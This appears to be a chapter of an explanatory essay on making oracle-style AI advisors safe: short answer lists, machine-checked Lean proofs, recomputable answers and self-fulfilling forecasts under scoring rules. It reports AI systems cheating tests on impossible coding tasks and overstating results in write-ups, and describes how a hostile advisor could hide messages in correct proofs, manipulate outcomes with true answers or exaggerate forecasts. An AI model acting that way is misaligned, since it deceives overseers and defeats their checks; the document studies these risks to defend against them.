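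*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, names joint winners of the low-bandwidth prize. One was a commenter called William_S, who proposed using the advisor to help find faults in plans for building safe AI. People would list possible lines of criticism, and the advisor would pick one. The people would then spend a fixed period thinking about that criticism and another chosen at random, and reward the advisor if its choice proved more useful. This applies the funding method to researchers' time. The worst answer wastes some of that time, which makes the question unusually safe. But the advisor can only point to criticisms already on the list.

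Wei Dai won the other half of the prize for a proposal to detect crime. The advisor would name a place to look for evidence of the most serious crime under way or in preparation. Its answer would combine coordinates anywhere on Earth with an item from a list of places such as "basement" or "browser history". Police would search there, search the suspects more thoroughly if they found enough evidence, and reward the advisor according to the seriousness of the crime.

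Dai's proposal is ingenious, but its list of possible answers is enormous. If each set of coordinates identifies a square ten metres across, the list needs about 1.5 trillion entries to cover the Earth's land surface alone. The advisor could also steer events with a true answer, as in the example of the minister's power grid. It could, for instance, expose a criminal whose arrest would bring down a government it opposed.

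Dai's "Bug Finder" entry has a safer structure. The advisor points to a location in a computer program and a type of error, and experts look for that error there. They can confirm a correct answer themselves, and a wrong one wastes only the time they spend looking. Dai noted, however, that attackers could use the method as well as defenders.

### Chess players with untrustworthy advisors

These proposals leave open how people would handle short advice from a more capable source that may be hostile. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this with chess. A player would receive advice from a much stronger program designed to make the player either win or lose. The player would know the odds of each kind of program but not which one was advising. The researchers could vary the form of the advice, from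 a single move to several moves with reasons. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep it or switch to one the advisor had suggested, so a switch would show that the advice had persuaded the player.

One important result would be the level of trust below which players do best to ignore the advisor. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because askers could then use fewer advisors of doubtful loyalty. In a simple example, a prize is behind one of ten doors, a friendly advisor always names the right door, and a hostile one always names a wrong door. A player who guesses wins 10% of the time, so following the advice is better whenever the advisor is more than 10% likely to be friendly.

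Miller and colleagues also describe a game in which the player opens two doors in turn. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly advisor can prove itself by naming the door with the great prize first, because a hostile advisor would never give that prize away. Now suppose another door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile advisor will then give away the great prize to win the player's trust, so a good first answer no longer proves that the advisor is friendly. A pension fund that raises its stakes after a hundred good forecasts is in the same position.

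The proposal contains no experimental results. In November 2023, *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported a small human version, in which a player called Alex faced a computer with help from one honest and two lying advisors. Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest advisor. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the game ended before he could exploit it. At one point he invented a danger to Alex's queen to discourage a move that the honest advisor supported. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie may have saved Alex from losing.

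In Zane's second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and the advisors were far stronger. Short of time, Max followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, which the honest advisor called a horrible blunder, and lost. Afterwards, Max was sure that the advisor who had suggested the capture was lying, and identified the other liar with 90% confidence after learning that there were two. Alex had won the first game despite misjudging the advisors. Zane never organized a third game, and two games can't establish much. The advisors could also argue at length, so neither game tested whether short answers are safer.

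*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) later measured how much very short advice can achieve. A strong chess program supplied occasional moves to a weaker one. The weaker program averaged 0.51 points per game on its own, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-chosen move raised the average to 0.66, or to 0.71 with a better method of choosing when to intervene, and two moves raised it to 0.82. The advice was meant to help and both players were machines, but the result shows that a few bits of information can change an outcome substantially if the advisor chooses when to give them.

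### When one bit is enough

A short list of allowed answers limits how much an advisor can add to the danger of a random choice, but it doesn't make the choices themselves less dangerous. Suppose a general asks whether to attack at dawn, and the advisor can only answer yes or no. If attacking would start a disastrous war, a coin toss would start it half the time. With two possible answers, the advisor can at most double the risk of a random answer, but here that raises it from 50% to 100%, so the limit is correct but useless.

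The asker therefore has to remove the dangerous entries, which is difficult for someone who knows less than the advisor. Armstrong simulated a forecasting program that could "cheat" by answering close to 2.5, which represented tricking its users or hacking the test. When the program could choose from 101 values between −5 and 5, it found the cheat and then gave no other answer. When it could choose only from the 11 whole numbers, it never cheated, because none of them was close enough to 2.5. The shorter list was safe partly by luck, since it would have included the cheat if the cheat had been at 3.

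A list can also be dangerous because the answer may lead the asker to skip a necessary action, so even "do nothing" may be the worst option on it. In another contest entry, Dai proposed asking the advisor to pick the course of action with the best consequences from a list written by people. A commenter imagined that a hostile AI was about to emerge and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The advisor would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could reward the advisor with the maximum score after taking over.

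The general can reduce the danger by asking about an earlier step, such as which of eight reports of troop movements the analysts should recheck first. The worst answer would then waste a morning, which is harmless unless the enemy is about to attack.

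## Preferring questions whose answers can be checked

A short list protects an asker only if the asker can keep dangerous entries off it. The asker can also test an answer after it arrives and ignore it if it fails. This suits questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose someone has forgotten the four-digit code to their safe. Trying all 10,000 possible codes at three seconds each would take more than eight hours. If an advisor suggests 7306, the owner can check it in three seconds. With a fifth digit, trying every code would take ten times as long, but checking the advisor's suggestion would take hardly any longer.

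The owner also doesn't need to trust whoever suggested the code, because the right code opens the safe even if it came from a thief. An asker who acts only on answers that pass a check only has to apply the worst-answer test to those answers. If several answers pass, the advisor's motives still matter because the advisor can choose among them, as it did with the minister and the power grid.

For some questions, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. If a haulage firm asks for a route through fifty towns that is shorter than 2,000 km, it can check the answer by adding up the distances. But if it asks for the shortest possible route, it also has to rule out any shorter one, which may be as hard as the original problem. Similarly, a bank can confirm a bug that an advisor points out in its software, but it can't easily confirm that no bugs remain. Unless the advisor can supply a proof,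 it is therefore better to ask for something that meets a stated requirement, such as a maximum length, than for the best option or an assurance that nothing has been missed.

### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematical proofs can be checked the most reliably. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, and the eloquence of the argument doesn't affect the result.

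The idea of using such checks to make oracles safer predates today's AI systems. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treated computer algebra programs, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs made mistakes in special cases, such as when one gave the integral of *x*ⁿ as *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1). That formula divides by zero when *n* = −1, where the correct answer is ln *x*. Sarma and Hay wanted to connect such programs to theorem provers like Lean, partly because checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding one. They also worried that a superintelligent oracle could hide a complicated plan behind answers its users found hard to verify.

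In 2017, writing a formal proof was often harder than doing the same mathematics on paper, so people mainly used the method for critical software and computer hardware. AI has since removed much of that labour. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

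The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they had confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
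- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

They used several checkers because a kernel is a program and may contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean has had such a bug. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Sutherland also found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion.

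Together, these checks guarantee that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That was fairly easy in this case because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it carefully. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

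### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can easily look right but be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The attempt also allows zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

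That slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is much more dangerous. Suppose a railway asks an advisor to prove that its signalling program never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. If the formal statement covers only timetables with a single train, the advisor can easily prove it, and Lean will accept the proof even if the program would cause a crash when more than one train is running.

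Some statements are too long to check at a glance. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. A month earlier, OpenAI had released Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might well have assumed so.

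The railway should therefore write the formal statement itself, or have people it trusts write it, before asking the advisor the question. An asker should write a fixed list of answers for the same reason.

### What else a correct proof can contain

Most theorems have many correct proofs, and an advisor can choose among them. If a proof uses twenty intermediate results that could appear in any order, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 61 bits of information. A choice from a list of 32 answers carries five. Names and comments can carry far more, and 17 million lines could hide the text of many books. The kernel would accept all of these versions, so a correct proof can still contain a long message from the advisor.

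How much this matters depends on whether people read the proof. If only a machine checks it, people learn only whether it was accepted. The advisor can still withhold a proof or submit a bad one on purpose, so it controls that one bit of information. The railway could have a machine check the proof about its signals and then delete it before anyone reads it. This would be a practical use for a design like the theorem-proving machine on Arbital. If the advisor fails to produce a proof, the railway learns very little, since the program may be safe anyway.

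The computer that checks a proof needs protection too, because compiling Lean code can run other instructions. Xena describes examining a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic's request. The proof first went into a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the validity checks on an export, a record of the logical steps that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

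Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems. It was still incomplete and left the central inequality unproved. People who study such a proof learn the methods that the advisor chose. An advisor that wanted people to develop a theory useful for breaking codes could use that theory to prove an unrelated theorem, and every line would be correct. This danger is hypothetical, and the checks on the Riemann proof were not designed to detect it.

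An asker can reduce the hidden content in a proof by removing comments, replacing names and putting the steps in a standard order. Shorter proofs also leave less room for hidden content. Rubinstein checked a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, which appeared on 25 November and is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original. But rearranging or shortening a proof doesn't remove the influence of its methods, because readers want to learn them.

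### Answers that anyone can recompute

Anyone with a computer who knows the method can recompute many useful answers that are not theorems. One such answer concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of signing data and protecting messages. US standards adopted in 2000 include numbers called seeds, which determine part of the mathematics behind each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

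The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had produced the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase such as "Bob and Jerry rule". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda checked an answer three years after offering a reward for it. Valsorda wrote a separate program that followed the proposed method. If the program starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the seed of a curve called P-256.

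A match with a published seed is convincing even if Claude was trying to deceive everyone, because it is so unlikely to happen by luck. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 candidates for each second, the method could produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds of that length. The chance that one of the candidates would match a particular published seed by luck is therefore less than 1 in 10³⁶, and the same method also produces the seeds of the other curves.

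Recomputing the seeds doesn't answer every question about them. The method yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda could not explain why the others are missing. A match also doesn't prove that the curves have no hidden weakness. Valsorda argued, however, that even if the NSA had been free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options. This rules out the best-known proposal for how the NSA might have selected a weak curve, which required about a trillion times as many. Someone who suspects a different kind of weakness still has to judge whether a billion options would have been enough.

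When an answer is too large to recompute in full, the asker can recompute a random sample. Suppose a city receives 1,000 estimated bus journey times and recalculates 20 of them. If 5% of the estimates are wrong, there is a 64% chance that the sample contains at least one error. But if the advisor has falsified only the estimate that will decide where a new line goes, the chance of catching it is 2%. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting carelessness than at detecting a single well-chosen lie. The city would do better to recalculate every figure that could change its decision.

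### Answers that need an experiment

Other answers need a test in the physical world. If an advisor suggests a stronger alloy, a laboratory can cast a small bar and break it. Experiments are usually slower than calculations, and the asker has to act on the answer before knowing whether it is right. Melting a few grams of metal carries little risk, but growing a new virus to find out whether it spreads as predicted could start the epidemic the asker was trying to prevent.

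An experiment also confirms only what it measures. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure in a twelve-week trial, and none of the 300 patients dies. The trial is good evidence about blood pressure, but it could have missed a death rate of up to about 1 in 100, or liver damage that takes five years to appear. A drug from an honest advisor carries these risks like any other new drug, but an advisor with aims of its own could search for a drug that passes the trial and does its harm afterwards. The company can make this harder by adding tests that the advisor doesn't know about.

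The asker should also keep control of the test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic has since replaced, tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

Tests are especially useful when the advisor reports on its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a way of training language models that worked as well as one human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the published technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anyone can measure how well such a technique works by training a model with it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's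 gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The agents overstated these results in their write-ups, and the article's subtitle warns that AI can't yet do this work "but it will claim otherwise". A research manager who read only the write-ups would have overrated the new methods. This doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone, but the manager would be misled either way. Measured performance is a much better basis for a decision than a capable system's description of its own success.

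### Questions that resist checking

A government cannot use a proof checker or a laboratory experiment to check advice on whether to join a military alliance. Even if the alliance ends in war, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a class of questions that people can evaluate only by "just thinking about it", including philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debates. People have been much less successful at reaching agreement on these questions than on physics or mathematics.

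When people can't test an answer, they tend to judge it by whether it is detailed and coherent. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is so detailed and consistent. The detective assumes that Bob couldn't have invented such a good story, which would be false if Bob were a superintelligence. Similarly, a forty-page case for the alliance with no contradictions would be some evidence of careful work by a junior official, but it shows very little when the advisor is far more capable than its readers, because the advisor could have written an equally consistent case for staying out.

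Carlsmith therefore recommends judging the process that produced an answer as well as the answer. A reader who can't evaluate a physics textbook can still check its authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. With an AI, this means studying how it behaves on questions whose answers people can check and looking inside it for signs of deception. This evidence is weaker if the AI can recognise when people are testing it.

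### Can a checkable answer be important enough?

Some people think the most important answers will always be impossible to check. In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), Yudkowsky considers a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to stop anybody from building an AI that destroys the world. Humans can't carry out such an act today, so an AI's plan for one would have to use facts that humans don't know. They therefore couldn't foresee all of the plan's effects. If they could, Yudkowsky argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that subject. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and sufficient to save the world.

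He uses an air conditioner as a comparison. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew yet.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking a solution is much easier than producing one. He also rejects the idea that everything depends on one decisive act. He argues that AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing safety research or by convincingly demonstrating the risk. He presents these points mostly without detailed argument.

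Part of the dispute is about what a check has to establish. The person from the thirteenth century could confirm that the air conditioner does its job by switching it on and feeling the cold air, but that test could not have shown whether the gas inside was harmful. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and chemists worked out only in 1974 that these gases damage the ozone layer. Christiano's examples from research and development mostly concern whether something does its job. Yudkowsky wants to know everything else it will do, which is reasonable if the designer may have chosen it for a hidden effect. Engineers have little experience inspecting the work of a designer who is much cleverer than they are and trying to fool them.

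The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Christiano on one important point. Within a day, people confirmed a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, before anyone had written a full explanation for human readers. They could do this because the theorem's truth doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards. Whether a plan is good depends on what happens when people carry it out, and no program can check that the way a proof checker's kernel checks a theorem.

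Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against a grand plan that has to work the first time, but much weaker against a long series of modest answers, each of which people can test before using it. It is harder to say whether modest answers could add up to enough. Christiano thinks AI will become very useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, Yudkowsky's conclusion is much less worrying.

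### Which safety research can people check?

Christiano's hope rests on safety research, so it matters how much of that research people can check. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. In the first, people only need to see whether a number, such as a model's error rate, has improved. In the second, ordinary science, they check whether the experiments were sound, the theory fits the data and the mathematics is correct. In the third, conceptual research, they have no measurements or proofs to settle an argument. Safety research includes all three, and Carlsmith is much more hopeful about handing the first two to AI. He proposes using AI to do a great deal of experimental work first, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

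In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. On safety benchmarks, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, without making the model less capable. It also worked in a separate test of the model's behaviour over long conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. The researchers could check these results by measuring the trained models, so they didn't have to trust the agents.

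But a good score on a deception benchmark doesn't prove that a model will be honest when a lie could bring it real power. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute regard this as a central difficulty. Developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster to see what it does, so they measure substitutes and judge how much those reveal. People make that judgement badly. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments corrected them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may release it before anything corrects the mistake, and may not get a second attempt.

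Errors in this kind of research may be especially hard to find when AI does the research. Agents trained to win reviewers' approval may produce work that only looks sound, like the transit plans in Kumar and Garrabrant's example. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even from agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything.

They also warn that individually sound results can add up to false confidence. Suppose a company has five studies suggesting that its new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Studies by copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one.

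Someone who can't check the answer to a question can sometimes ask a narrower one whose answer is easier to check. A person who believes that governments should never lie to their citizens could ask for a case in which following that rule would have terrible consequences, and then judge the case, instead of asking for a complete theory of political honesty. A government considering an alliance could ask which factual claims in its own analysis are false, and look them up. Its staff could also check the argument step by step. They would still depend on the advisor to mention the errors that matter, and an advisor that wanted the alliance to go ahead could correct several small mistakes and leave out a serious one.

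## Asking for forecasts that people will read

Anyone can check tomorrow's weather forecast by waiting a day. Waiting is a much less reliable check when people act on the advisor's forecast, because the forecast then helps cause the outcome. If a forecast that a bank will fail causes the bank to fail, for example, the forecast will look accurate afterwards.

### How a forecast changes its own outcome

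Suppose a traffic service forecasts the chance of a jam on a motorway on Friday evening. If it publishes no forecast, the chance is 90%. For every ten points in a published forecast, enough drivers take another road to cut the chance by five points. If the service announces 90%, the chance falls to 45%. If it announces 20%, few drivers change their plans and the chance is 80%. The only forecast that stays correct after it is announced is 60%, which cuts the chance by 30 points, from 90% to 60%.

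A forecast is self-consistent if its probability is still correct after people have read it and reacted. If *p* is the announced probability and *f*(*p*) is the actual probability after they react, this means *f*(*p*) = *p*, which researchers call a fixed point. For the motorway, *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*.

Social scientists once argued about whether a public forecast of human behaviour could be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the dispute to 1928 and notes that economists showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists. When the forecast is a single probability *p*, the event has some probability *f*(*p*) once *p* is published. *f*(*p*) can't be below 0 when *p* is 0, or above 1 when *p* is 1, so if it changes without sudden jumps, it must equal *p* at some point. But there may be several such points, and the usual way of rewarding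 forecasters doesn't reliably lead to any of them.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which an honest probability earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common example is the quadratic score. If an advisor announces a probability *p* of rain, it receives

- 2*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if it rains
- 2(1 − *p*) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if it stays dry

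A forecast of 80% therefore earns 0.92 if it rains and −0.28 if it doesn't. If the actual chance of rain is *q*, the expected score works out as

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The first part of the score, *q*² + (1 − *q*)², measures how predictable the weather is. It is 1 when the outcome is certain and 0.5 when it is a coin toss. The last term is a penalty for the gap between the announced chance and the actual chance, *q*. Forecasting the weather doesn't change it, so the advisor can raise its score only by reducing the penalty, which it does by announcing *q*.

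When people react to the forecast, *q* becomes *f*(*p*), and the advisor can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable. The chipmaker's advisor did this when it forecast a share price of $1.

### The bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual chance of a run is

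*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The product is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The table gives the quadratic score for these and a few others.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
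| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An advisor that gives only self-consistent forecasts, and wants the best score, will never announce 60%. It has no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the depositors' bank will probably survive after one forecast and fail after the other. Both forecasts earn 0.82 because the score depends only on accuracy and predictability, and a bank that will probably fail is as predictable as one that will probably survive.

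An advisor that is free to announce any forecast scores highest by exaggerating and saying that a run is certain. Compared with announcing an honest 90%, it gains 0.078 because the outcome becomes more predictable and loses only 0.006 because the forecast is less accurate. The advisor has made the run more likely and also overstated how likely it is.

### Why the honest forecast rarely scores best

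Small exaggerations benefit the advisor for the same reason. If the advisor announces 9% instead of the self-consistent 10%, the actual chance falls to about 9.6%. The advisor gains 0.0061 because the outcome is more predictable and incurs a penalty of 0.00008, about an eightieth as much. The penalty is tiny because it grows with the square of the error, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to the change.

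Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a self-consistent forecast at exactly the point where a small change in the announcement has no effect.

This matters even when the advisor has little influence. Suppose each point added to a forecast raises the actual chance by only a fifth of a point, and the one self-consistent forecast is 87.5%. An advisor that announces 87.5% expects a score of 0.781. If it announces 100%, the actual chance is 90% and it expects a score of 0.8. The best-scoring forecast is therefore wrong by ten points.

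The same researchers ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. In one set, they generated random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 cases. The average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, about what you get by overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by the same amount. Errors above 5 to 10% were common. These were toy models with linear reactions, so they are weak evidence of how often a real advisor would be this far off.

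### Can a better scoring rule repair this?

For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can in principle keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the asker likes, provided the asker knows a limit on how strongly the actual chance responds to the announced one.

The repair has a serious practical drawback. Suppose the actual chance can change as fast as the announced one, and the asker wants the two to stay within 0.01 of each other, on the same measure of distance. The scoring rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof must then penalize an error near 67% more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A human forecaster might stand to lose millions of dollars for the first error and a few cents for the second, and an AI trained this way might never learn to forecast well near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every scoring rule that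 achieves such accuracy has very uneven penalties.

The repair also leaves the scoring rule to determine whether the bank survives or fails. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the advisor still scores best near the highest or lowest of them. The rule in the proof gives higher scores towards one end of the scale, so whoever writes it in effect decides which way the advisor will push the depositors.

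No proper scoring rule can make the possible error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, as there would be if the newspaper asked whether the bank will survive, fail or be bought by a rival. When the advisor's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues found it more promising to change what the advisor tries to achieve. An advisor could treat the current chance of a bank run as given, adjust its forecast to match, see how the chance changes, and repeat. If it starts at 50%, it finds that the actual chance is 47.6%, moves its forecast there, and eventually settles at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it climbs to 90%. It ends with an honest forecast and never picks an outcome to improve its score, but the bank's fate then depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

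### Where the incentive arises

These results all assume that the advisor considers how its forecast will affect its score. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how its developers reward it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to find such incentives by drawing causal diagrams.

A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision the system makes, one for its reward, and others for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. For a system rewarded for correct answers, the important part is:

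answer → state of the world → reward

Arrows also run directly from the question and the answer to the reward, because judging whether an answer is correct requires knowing both. To look for an incentive, the designer deletes any arrows that carry information the system doesn't need for its decision. The system can have an incentive to influence anything that still has a path of arrows leading to the reward.

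The state of the world passes this test because it helps determine whether the answer is correct. The arrow from the answer to the world also lets the system influence that state, so it might issue a self-fulfilling forecast, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The question about the ore samples has no arrow from the answer to the gold.

The test shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether a particular system has learned to act on it. It also shows where a designer can intervene. The designer can cut the arrow from the answer to the world, for example by scoring only answers that nobody reads, or let people read the answers but cut the arrow from the world to the reward.

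### Scientist AI: no reward for what happens next

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggests having the AI make predictions about a simulated world that it does not affect. It also suggests withholding answers that would improperly influence events such as elections.

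In a 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues take a different approach to forecasts that people read, separating the system that estimates probabilities from the program that decides what to publish.

The predictor learns only from fixed data and gets no reward for what happens after people read its answers. It is trained to estimate the probability that follows from that data and a broad set of starting assumptions. Developers may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations to explain.

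The data also distinguish facts from claims. A laboratory measurement is recorded as a fact, while a newspaper's statement that a bank is sound is recorded only as something the newspaper said. The predictor then has to work out whether the statement is true, rather than just learn to imitate newspapers.

For the bank, the publishing program would query the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper announced 10%, then 20%, and so on. The predictor's answers give the values of *f*. The program would then find the forecasts that stay correct after publication, which are 10%, 60% and 90%, and choose among them by rules that people have written and can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm, which would presumably select 10%. If no forecast were self-consistent, the program could publish the one that came closest. It could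 also withhold the forecast if publishing would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing.

This is better than leaving the choice to a score, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. Under a rule against bank runs, the program's forecasts would calm depositors at a badly managed bank as readily as those at a sound one, and depositors at the badly managed bank might lose more a year later. The audit shows the public which rule the program followed, so people can argue about whether it was a good one.

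#### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by their distance from the training target. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were 1 in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

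These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can directly calculate either quantity in practice. Researchers could show that dangerous predictors are common by finding many of them, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that they are rare. The reason to think they are rare is that major harm usually requires many coordinated errors. For instance, a predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge thousands of conversations in the same direction before the chatbot could seriously harm many users. Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident if training never rewards it.

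That reasoning is much less reassuring about the bank, where one published number may be enough to start a run, without thousands of coordinated errors. The depositors' main protection would be accurate estimates of how they will react and the rules of the publishing program.

The argument also depends on other assumptions:

- The data contain enough information about the world, and nobody has selected them to produce a harmful predictor.
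- With enough computing power, training brings the predictor close to its target.
- The predictor understands statements in roughly the way people intend them.
- Publishing many forecasts that are each acceptable does not add up to an unacceptable risk.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, several predictors that affect one another, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and that it doesn't show the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. They also specify what the process for sorting facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a complete method for doing it. The design is therefore a serious research proposal, and an asker can't yet rely on it like a tested product.

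### Reporting a range fixed by rule

Heitzig agrees that an advisor should not choose among self-consistent forecasts for its own reasons. He sees nothing wrong with forecasts influencing people, since people consult an advisor to act on what it says. He proposes removing the choice by having the advisor report a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance.

He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a bleak one does the opposite. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, but 80% is unstable. If the forecast is slightly lower, the actual chance drifts down towards 10%, and if it is slightly higher, the chance drifts up towards 90%. With no forecast, the chance of success is 40%.

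Asking for the smallest set that contains whatever happens after people read it doesn't settle which forecast to report, because {10%} and {90%} would each be correct once people read it, and neither is smaller than the other. The range from 0% to 100% would also be correct, but it gives the founder no information.

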